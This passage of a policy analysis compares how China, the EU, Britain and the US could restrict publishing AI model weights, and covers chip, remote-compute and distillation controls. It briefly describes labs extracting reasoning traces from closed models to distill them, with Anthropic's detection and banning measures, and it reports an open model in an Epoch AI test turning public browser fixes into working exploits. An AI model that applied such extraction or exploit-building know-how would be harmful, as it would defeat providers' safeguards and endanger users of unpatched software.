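Private transfers would face the closest review. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, although a Chinese company could get an automatic licence to put the model on its own foreign cloud. Baidu would probably need an ordinary licence to install ERNIE 5.0, whose weights are closed, on a Malaysian bank's computers.

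Getting a licence takes two steps under the existing regulations. First, the commerce and science ministries have 30 working days to review the application, and the exporter may not hold substantive negotiations with the buyer until they approve it. The exporter then signs a contract and applies for the licence, which can take another 15 working days.

Hosted access would need no licence. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. It says that serving foreigners with a restricted model through websites, apps or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model, is not a technology export. The same is true of lightweight versions that run on a user's own device.

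The US Commerce Department did almost the reverse in June, when it required a licence for foreign use of Claude Fable 5 even though the weights stayed on the company's servers. The Chinese approach is easier to follow and lets companies keep selling their services abroad. It also means that export law doesn't stop foreign companies from trying to distill Chinese models.

### The first registrations

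Under the temporary duty, a company has to register in four situations:

- It transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad.
- It licenses the technology for use abroad.
- The technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign entity.
- The ministry tells it to register for some other reason.

The last of these resembles an American "is informed" letter, except that the company must register rather than get a licence. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. On the form, they state who will receive the technology, where the recipient is, what the recipient will use it for and how much the deal is worth.

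Those questions suit a sale better than a public release, which has no single recipient. But an open licence allows people abroad to use the technology, so publication probably falls under the second situation.

The first reported cases support that reading. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed their open releases and overseas licensing. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) translated this as having "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which suggests that officials had approved the releases. The announcement requires companies only to register. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so this was not the company's first permission to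 operate abroad.

The two companies finished registering within six days of the announcement, so the process can be quick. But the report comes from an account meant to reassure the industry, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions about it. It is also too early to know what officials would do if a company tried to register a model that worried them.

The third situation resembles the case of Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. According to Rong, Meta agreed that December to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026, using their power to review foreign investments. Manus announced in August that the deal was off. The Chinese government could already stop a foreign company from acquiring Chinese AI technology,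 and the registration duty gives it earlier warning.

### Why open release stayed easy

Officials had considered much stricter rules. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks from June 2026, led by the commerce ministry and attended by Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, about restricting foreign access to both open and closed models. The options included a tiered scheme, with light registration for basic tools and a rule keeping the most capable future models inside China. A group of legal scholars had also made an unofficial proposal. By July the ministry was also consulting chip companies, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

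The October draft is near the lenient end of that range for open releases. One likely reason is that a ban on publishing weights would undermine Chinese developers' business. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reported in August that Chinese developers had made four of the five best open-weight models. They publish weights to win users, and hope to earn money from cloud and support services when other companies build products on their models.

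Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against reading too much into President Xi Jinping's praise for open source at a conference in July. In the same speech Xi called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and Webster concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two aims. The draft leaves Beijing room to change course. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, a 2026 column in The Straits Times, argues that Beijing is allowing the supply of open models to continue while showing that it can stop it. That seems right, since the ministry could stop issuing automatic licences without a new law.

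### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models apply when a developer puts a model on the European market in the course of business, even if it charges nothing. Publishing weights for Europeans to download can count, wherever the developer is based. The rules have applied to new models since August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

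The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Chinese and Californian thresholds. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that number or learning that it will. It can try to show that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model that took less computation to train but is just as capable.

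The Commission can change the threshold without a new act and, unlike officials under the July text of the American FRONTIER Act, can lower it as well as raise it.

The Act exempts open-weight models from some of its duties, but only if they are below the systemic-risk level. For a model to qualify, its developer must also publish the weights, with information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share them.

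| Duty | Open-weight model without systemic risk | Open-weight model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Exempt | Applies |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is foreign | Exempt | Applies |
| Have a policy on copyright | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Applies | Applies |
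| Test the model, then assess and reduce systemic risks | Does not apply | Applies |
| Report serious incidents | Does not apply | Applies |
| Protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks | Does not apply | Applies |

For the most capable models, then, publishing the weights brings no exemption at all, which is the equal treatment MacCarthy wants from American law.

A developer might try to avoid the EU's rules by keeping its model out of the EU. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, did not grant companies based in the EU the right to use the model directly. A licence like that cannot stop anyone from copying the weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU and another company builds the model into a product for the EU market, the second company may become responsible for the developer's duties.

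### What the Code of Practice requires for weights

The AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for models with systemic risk but does not define the term in detail. A Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the Commission and published in July 2025, provides the detail. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral were among the first to sign. Meta refused, but it is still bound by the Act and can show compliance in another way.

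Signatories must first decide which attackers they need to stop, including at least criminal groups and dishonest insiders. They keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the files, limit who can access them and watch for unauthorised copying. If someone steals the weights, the company has five days to report it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would allow three days.

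A signatory does not have to provide this security for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A strong Chinese open-weight release can therefore reduce the number of models the rule covers, as with the similar exception in entry 4E091. The duty also ends when the developer publishes the model's weights, because they no longer need protection from theft.

The code covers publication through the developer's own risk assessment. Before release, a signatory must decide whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable, given how it plans to distribute the model. If the risks are unacceptable, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. The signatory reports its reasoning to the AI Office but does not have to wait for approval.

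### The power to restrict or recall a model

If a developer gets this decision wrong, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission tell the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first discuss the problem with the developer and make any promises the developer offers legally binding. A developer that does not do what the Commission asks risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

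The Commission must evaluate a model and find serious and substantiated grounds for concern before it can demand that a company reduce a systemic risk. The evaluation can include access to the model through an API or to its source code. These requirements take time to meet, but they give developers more protection than Anthropic had in June. Developers can also challenge the Commission in the EU's courts.

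The delay matters most for an open-weight model, because a recall cannot reach copies that people have already downloaded. The power could be effective if the Commission used it between the developer's notification and the release. But the Act requires no waiting period between the two, so the Commission might not have time to act. The rules are also tied to a model's arrival on the market, so a developer could argue that a ban before release came too early.

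European free-speech law might allow a waiting period. The European Court of Human Rights does not forbid prior restraint but examines it very carefully. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), it accepted a temporary ban on newspaper reports about *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir, but found that the ban became unjustified once the book was on sale in the United States. A developer could make the same argument if equally capable weights were already available. It would first have to persuade a court that publishing weights is a form of expression, a question no more settled in Europe than in America.

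### What the Dual-Use Regulation adds

The AI Act covers the European market, so it may not apply if a European developer sells its weights only to a customer outside the EU. Exports come under the Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, which has a common list of controlled goods, software and technology. National authorities issue the licences. Sending a file electronically to someone outside the EU counts as an export.

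When the EU updated its export control list in 2025, it added items such as quantum computers and chip-making equipment, but not model weights. The list exempts software and technology in the public domain, meaning those available without restrictions on further sharing. So even a new entry for weights would not restrict open release unless the EU also changed that exemption.

The regulation treats unlisted items much as American end-use rules do. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities inform it that an item may be used in weapons of mass destruction, or for military purposes in a country under an arms embargo. A French official could use this power to stop Mistral from sending closed weights to a foreign weapons laboratory. Article 9 also lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights, so France could put closed weights on a national list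 without waiting for the other 26 members. But a developer might then keep its weights in another EU country, since the regulation does not restrict most transfers within the EU.

### British law

Britain's Export Control Act 2002 comes closer than American law to settling whether a government may control publication. It lets ministers control exports and electronic transfers of technology by order, for purposes that include national security and preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In April 2024 they used it to add quantum computers and some advanced chip technology to Britain's export control list, without waiting for other countries to agree. They could add closed weights in the same way.

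Section 8 of the act protects scientific communication and the freedom to make information public. Ministers may restrict either only when necessary, and only as far as necessary. An order covering every large model would probably fail that test, but one covering only models with proven abilities to attack critical infrastructure might pass, at least until someone abroad published a similar model.

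Britain's current export lists exclude technology in the public domain, so publishing weights does not need a licence. To require one, ministers would have to write an exception for weights, as BIS would in the United States. They would have a clearer legal basis than BIS, because the British act expressly covers restrictions on publication.

Another statute, the National Security and Investment Act 2021, covers some transfers within Britain. It lets the government block deals that give someone control over sensitive assets, including software and valuable technical information. In July 2022 the government used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. The government could presumably also stop a British developer from licensing closed weights to a British start-up that was a security risk. American export law would not cover the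 equivalent deal between two American companies with only American staff. The act would not help with open release, because there is no particular buyer.

None of these laws requires frontier developers to test their models. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim. Ministers had talked about making companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and establishing the AI Security Institute in law, but by the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill. The institute could examine Kimi K3 before Moonshot AI published it, but had no legal power to delay the release. Unless a bill included that power, the government would learn more about models but still couldn't stop anyone from publishing them.

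### One model in four places

Suppose a company is about to publish the 2.5 trillion weights of a new model under a standard open licence. It trained the model on ordinary public data, using 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The table shows what the law would require if the company were American, Chinese, European or British. It also covers what would apply if the company instead sold a copy of the weights to a cloud company in Singapore, or kept them and sold hosted access abroad.

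| Company's home | Publishing the weights | Selling a copy to Singapore | Selling hosted access abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably no federal licence; California requires a report | Usually no licence | Usually no licence, though the June letter required one |
| China, now | Registration first | Registration first | No registration |
| China, under the draft | Automatic licence | Ordinary licence | No licence |
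| European Union | No licence, but all systemic-risk duties apply | Usually no export licence | Usually no export licence |
| Britain | No licence | Usually no licence | Usually no licence |

In the United States, the exclusion for published material would take the weights outside the export regulations. Mainly state duties would remain, such as the report required by California's SB 53.

The Chinese company would meet two of the three tests, and one is enough. For now it would fill in the registration form before publishing. Under the draft it would apply for an automatic licence, and officials would have to depart from their stated policy to stop it. If the training data had included core data, the company could not export the model at all. None of the other three systems has such a rule.

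The European company's model took twelve times as many operations to train as the Act requires for the presumption, so it would have passed the EU's threshold early in training. The Commission should therefore have known about the model well before release. The company would have to test the model, deal with the risks and keep the weights secure until publication, but it could then publish them without permission. A British company would have none of these duties if it had no customers or users in the EU, but it would struggle to avoid having users there once anyone could download the weights.

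The EU's rules also apply to foreign developers. If the Chinese company posted its model on Hugging Face for Europeans to use, it would need a representative in the EU and have to meet the same safety duties as Mistral. The same would apply to the American company, though the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European staff or assets.

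## The view that control fails without agreement among countries

None of these four legal systems clearly requires a company to get an official's permission before it publishes a frontier model's weights. If one of them did, developers in the other three could carry on as before. People who think control needs agreement among countries argue as follows:

- Developers in several countries can build models of roughly equal capability.
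- Once one developer publishes its weights, people everywhere can download them.
- The least restrictive of those countries therefore determines what the whole world can get, however strict the others are.

Some people conclude that governments should agree on a common rule, while others conclude that the United States should not restrict its own developers. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that limits on American open-weight models probably could not slow Chinese progress and would send users to Chinese models.

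### The arithmetic of the least restrictive country

Suppose country i permits the publication of a dangerous model with probability pᵢ. To find the chance that at least one public copy exists, multiply together the chances that each country holds back and subtract the result from one:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If, for illustration, five countries each have an independent 10% chance of permitting publication, the probability P that at least one permits it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. If one of them bans publication completely, P falls to 34%.

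Suppose one country has a 90% chance of permitting publication and the other four still have a 10% chance each. P is then 93.4%, and a complete ban by one of the four cautious countries lowers it only to 92.7%. If the permissive country's chance drops to 10% instead, P falls to 41%. A cautious government would therefore gain far more by persuading the permissive country than by tightening its own law.

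*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the same formula to people who aren't reckless. They all want the common good but sometimes misjudge it. In one of the paper's examples, four such people are enough to make the chance of a harmful action about 50%. The paper also discusses the hydrogen-bomb article in *The Progressive*. Perhaps four governments knew how the bomb worked and all kept it secret, but the magazine's staff worked it out.

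An agreement among governments would therefore have to bind private developers too. Gul (2026) says in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that China has dozens of strong AI companies. If ten companies in a country each had an independent 5% chance of publishing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40%. A national rule could lower the risk from all ten at once, which is why the argument is usually about countries.

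The same arithmetic makes agreement difficult. If a treaty needs five signatures and each country has a 90% chance of signing, the chance that all five sign is only 59%.

### Where the formula goes wrong

Multiplying the chances makes sense only if the countries decide independently, but they influence each other. A serious attack using an open-weight model might persuade them all to restrict publication. If five countries each had a 10% chance of allowing publication and always made the same decision, the chance of a public copy would be 10%, compared with 41% if they decided independently.

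Competition could push the other way, because a ban in one country leaves more customers for developers elsewhere. If the five countries never permitted publication at the same time, the chance would be 50%.

Developers also learn from each other's models. Axios reported that the security company Graphistry suggested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.AI did not respond to a request for comment. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's technology. If these allegations are true, American limits on hosted access might also delay a Chinese open release.

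The conclusion about the permissive country still holds. If one country has a 90% chance of permitting publication, the chance of a public copy is at least 90%, whatever the others decide. But what other countries do could change that 90%.

### How many countries can supply such a model

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

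Other countries have capable models, such as Mistral's in France, but many national projects rely on Chinese weights. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Alibaba's Qwen. These projects enable more countries to adapt a strong model, but not to train one. As few as two countries may therefore be able to independently publish a model close to the frontier. That would make an agreement easier to negotiate, but one permissive country would still be enough to undermine a ban.

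### How far open models are behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent measurement of the lag between closed and open-weight models, using an index of general ability designed to compare models over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because nobody had published a better open-weight model.

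Epoch AI avoids this dependence on the date by averaging the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It found a lag of four months, but it counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was significantly better. When it required the open model to score higher, the lag was six months.

The difference in scores also suggests the longer estimate. Open models were eight points behind on Epoch AI's index, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, which makes the lag nearly seven months. The true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models.

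Hacking ability matters more to many governments than a general score. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open model GLM-5.2 was four months behind leading closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on longer attacks against simulated networks. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that these results do not predict whether open models will soon match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

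In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking, so it is unclear whether the gap has kept narrowing.

| Measurement | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
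| Epoch AI, Chinese against American models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average |

The US government's estimates of the lag are mostly at the longer end. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, it judged the model to be about eight months behind the frontier. It later found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

Measures that use scores instead of dates can make the gap look much smaller. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, Caixin Global (2026) reports. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of coding tests when it launched in July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The following week, British and American evaluators found it far behind on hacking. A government worried about one dangerous ability should measure the gap in that ability.

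The gap could also widen. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as they face export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

### What a ban by the leading country gains

Suppose an American developer would have published a model on 1 January, and a Chinese developer publishes an equally capable one on 1 July. An American ban keeps that capability off the internet for six months. After that, anyone can download the Chinese model, even though the American one is still private.

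The ban delays public access less if the American developer would have waited anyway, and not at all if the foreign model comes first. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. By Raschka's measure, it was 175 days behind the closed frontier and scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had been public for 27 days. Blocking Ergo would not have delayed public access to that level of general ability, though it might have mattered if Ergo was unusually good at something dangerous.

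The leading American companies already keep their best weights private, so a ban on publishing weights would do little to lengthen the present gap unless one of them changed its policy. Preventing theft would do more to preserve the gap, since thieves could close it in a day by posting a frontier model's weights online.

### How developers and customers reacted in 2026

Graylin and Rosenwasser describe what followed the June order against Anthropic. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5, and promised access without borders. CAISI says the weights were published on 16 June. The city government of Rio de Janeiro then published a model built on Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised its own model as offering frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, recommended open-weight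 models to customers who wanted to control their fate.

Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence. They are probably right about the marketing, but Z.AI could not have trained GLM-5.2 overnight. The order gave the company a good moment to release a model it had already built.

Kimi K3 had a larger effect on the debate because it was much closer to the frontier. Moonshot AI announced it on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Sharma (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that the Trump administration considered trade restrictions on the company, but these would not have recalled the weights. The licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot AI, but a criminal with a copy can ignore the licence.

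Chinese open-weight models were already spreading quickly. They accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, according to Just Security. Their share was 17.1% in the year to August 2025, which suggests very fast growth, although the two counts may use different methods. On OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many companies' models, the Chinese share rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Many OpenRouter customers choose models by price, so the 61% figure probably overstates the Chinese share of the whole market.

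Customers outside the United States have reason to want a model that no foreign government can switch off. Sharma writes that Malaysian buyers believe they can control Chinese open-weight models. But these buyers may still depend on Chinese suppliers for the next version, and on cloud services and chips to run it. Many customers also hedge between American and Chinese models, and developers in Southeast Asia have built regional models from both.

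These figures are better evidence of what a country may lose by restricting its own developers than of whether the restriction fails to prevent harm. An attacker needs only one copy of the model, however many people have downloaded it. But the country may lose customers and influence to one without such a restriction.

### The incentives in a two-country game

A simple game shows why two governments might both allow publication even if both would be better off restricting it. In this example, which uses invented numbers, countries A and B have equally capable models. A country that publishes alone gains 4 points from new customers, investment and influence. If both publish, each gains 2. A country that restricts while the other publishes loses 1 point because customers leave. Once either model is public, attacks do 3 points of harm to each country, and publishing the second model adds none.

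| | B restricts | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −4, B: 1 |
| **A publishes** | A: 1, B: −4 | A: −1, B: −1 |

A does better by publishing whether B restricts (1 rather than 0) or publishes (−1 rather than −4). B has the same incentives, so both publish and each gets −1, although each would have got 0 if both had restricted. To achieve that, they would need an agreement that each could enforce, since either could gain by breaking it.

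If the harm is 6 points instead, publishing alone brings −2, so each country prefers to restrict if it expects the other to restrict. But if the other publishes, restricting brings −7 and publishing brings −4, so each prefers to publish. Neither country wants to break an agreement to restrict, but each needs good evidence that the other is keeping it.

With these numbers, a country gains 3 points by publishing after its rival has published, so it would restrict regardless of what its rival did only if publishing its own model caused more than 3 points of additional harm. This is most likely for the country with the more capable model, because the rival's release would not already have provided the same ability. The United States may therefore have good reason to restrict its best models even if other countries do not restrict theirs, especially because its leading companies earn money by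 keeping them closed.

China's incentives are different. Webster explains that open release has brought Chinese companies attention, investment and talent. They also have too few chips to serve every customer while training new models, so they benefit when customers run the models themselves. Sharma reports that Moonshot AI's revenue from hosted access has tripled since the company released Kimi K3. Publishing good models cheaply also puts pressure on American companies to lower their prices.

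Webster thinks Beijing would restrict publication if the security risks outweighed these benefits and it had no other way to reduce the risks. A cyberattack on important Chinese systems could prompt restrictions, as could a demonstration that a model helped someone develop a pathogen. He considers domestic dissent a less likely reason, because the government already monitors online communication closely. China's draft export rules would make restrictions easier to impose, since officials could stop granting automatic licences.

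Because China is behind, it also has less reason to accept limits early. American developers will probably discover a new danger first, and Chinese officials could then stop a similar model before anyone publishes it. This gives the United States a reason to share evidence of serious incidents quickly, because Chinese officials who believed the evidence might restrict a model in their own interest, without a treaty.

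Companies also sometimes withhold weights voluntarily. Z.AI planned to withhold GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks as part of a staged release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Alibaba kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed, probably for commercial reasons, but returned to publishing its best weights with Qwen 3.8. Neither decision is much of a substitute for an agreement, because Z.AI's planned delay was short and Alibaba soon reversed its decision.

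### Whether a few months help defenders

The main objection to this view is that a restriction can be useful even if it is temporary. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare by finding and fixing flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. In April 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Even a four-month delay could be valuable if defenders used it well.

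Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, sets out when it would be. Selected defenders get a real head start only if they finish deploying their protection before sophisticated attackers obtain a similar model and before the public release. If attackers obtain one at an average rate of λ per year, defenders deploy at a rate of μ per year and the public release comes after τ years, the chance of a head start is:

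μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's baseline for sophisticated attackers is λ = 0.95, so they need a little over a year on average. For a four-month window, τ is one third. If defenders need six months on average to deploy their protection, μ is 2 and the chance of a head start is 42%. If they need only one month, μ is 12 and the chance is 91%. Lengthening the window to seven months would raise the slower defenders' chance to only 56%. The rates are assumptions, not measurements, but in this example faster defence helps more than a longer restriction.

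A restriction can also delay defenders more than attackers. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers find a substitute faster than ordinary defenders, who need about 1.4 years on average. A spy agency can steal weights or distill a hosted model, which a small hospital probably can't do. After one year, immediate publication would have raised the attackers' chance of having the capability by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50.

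In Commey's model, the best choice can be to restrict an AI model, publish it immediately or give it to defenders first, depending on the assumptions. Publication would help petty criminals most, because they have few other ways to get a powerful model. They are also the group that restriction can delay most effectively, at least until a foreign developer publishes something similar.

In a recent test, Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at about $1,000 each. Defenders who use the preparation time to find and fix flaws therefore also have to get the updates to users before attackers can work out what was fixed.

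A delay of a few months may be enough to protect a browser that updates automatically. It would help hospitals and factories less, because they often run old equipment that they can't easily update. It would probably help even less against a model that made it easier to create a pathogen, since developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer. For dangers like that, a country that restricts alone would need a much larger lead, or would have to persuade the next country not to publish.

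## The view that one country or a small group can control enough alone

People who think one country can do enough alone, or with a few partners, want it to try to extend its lead by controlling the scarce inputs its rivals need. It can't stop published weights from spreading, but a developer needs much more than those weights to produce the next model. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, which a handful of companies design and manufacture. Running the largest models also takes expensive chips, and some developers train partly on the answers of stronger closed models.

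Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage of supply with so few providers that a government can supervise them all.

Restricting chips avoids most of the First Amendment difficulty, because a chip is not speech and nobody has to ask permission to publish. It can also affect developers in Beijing, whom an American licensing law could not easily punish. With less computing power, they would publish weaker models, or publish the same models later.

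### Advanced chips

The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, but it has not kept the rules steady. Officials used to presume that they would refuse a licence, but in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for some chips, including Nvidia's H200. The conditions listed by Baker McKenzie include enough supply for American customers, independent testing in the United States and checks on who will use the chips remotely.

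One aim of selling American chips to China was to keep Chinese companies dependent on them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* finds that the sales help Chinese developers train frontier models in the short term but do not appear to be changing China's push to make its own chips. If so, the United States gave up some of its lead for little benefit.

Chinese companies may also have bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. According to Quartz (2026), this became possible after the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance saying that such subsidiaries had needed licences since 2023. But Holland & Knight (2026) note that the guidance let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using the chips they had, without defining the term. Chip controls,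 like controls on weights, work much better before delivery than after, although officials can at least inspect a data centre.

On 3 December 2026 Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, and The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were seeking President Trump's approval.

### Rented computing power

Chinese developers can rent chips abroad that they can't import. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Stout reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of using restricted Nvidia servers through Thailand.

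The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so the rule also covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

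Morrison Foerster explain that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s. Running for a year at 40% of their top speed for 16-bit calculations, those chips would perform a little under 10^25 operations, so a training run of 10^26 would take them more than ten years. The limit hinders someone who only wants to run a published model much less, since one user ran Kimi K3 on sixteen H200s.

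An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a training run between connected sites, because the rule counts linked data centres as one. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after it has received the chips. Centres that were already serving them above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

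BIS also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose access to chips.

Officials did this under existing law, even though Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act. The rule controls the shipment and use of the chips instead of treating the rental as an export. Parts of the rule may still be challenged in court. The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals can be contested.

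### What Chinese developers expect to lose

In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar says he expects the rule to help protect America's lead in AI. The early evidence supports him. Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to take a year or longer between releases if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

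Suppose a developer releases a model that is two months behind the closed frontier. If its next model comes six months later, the lag grows from two months to eight and averages five. If the next model comes a year later, the lag grows to 14 months and averages eight. Doubling the interval therefore adds three months to the average lag, as long as the next model also starts two months behind. With less computing power, it might start further behind. But the public would wait less if another Chinese company released a good model in between.

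Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November. One source told The Business Times that the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Data centres in Asia have also begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7% from its end-of-October level, which is consistent with lost Chinese demand, though rental prices change for many reasons.

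These are forecasts made in the rule's first week, mostly by anonymous sources. Chinese companies that want it relaxed may also have reason to describe the damage as severe. A better test will be whether their 2027 releases are late.

### Protection against distillation

A developer can make up for some missing computing power by training on a stronger model's answers. The most useful answers include reasoning traces, the steps a model writes before its conclusion, because they show the new model how to work through a problem.

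*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes defences that Anthropic introduced in October 2026. Customers can no longer edit a conversation's history in ways that expose the model's reasoning. A two-stage detection system looks for accounts that collect answers in bulk, and Anthropic reports that the system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of cases. Suspected accounts get smaller quotas or a ban, and may have to pay for malicious requests that return nothing useful. Anthropic says that these measures reduced the amount of reasoning customers could extract by 90% to 99%, and that it banned tens of thousands of accounts.

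A source told The Business Times that such safeguards were part of the reason for GLM-5.5's delay. The importance of distillation is less certain. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites two sceptics. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not think distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance, and the researcher Nathan Lambert thinks its importance is overstated and declining. Ball's view is more credible because OpenAI has an interest in blaming distillation. Distillation may still save a developer months without being the main source of its model's ability.

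The defence is only as strong as the weakest provider's, because a developer banned by one company can turn to another. Anthropic has asked other American companies to adopt similar measures for this reason. This is easier to arrange than a treaty because there are few frontier developers and all of them are American. But nobody can limit how many answers a developer collects from an open-weight model running on its own chips, so each strong open-weight model released by an American company gives Chinese developers another source of answers to train their own models on.

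### Chinese models inside the United States

Chip rules and distillation defences affect the next Chinese model. A government worried about one that Americans already use needs other powers.

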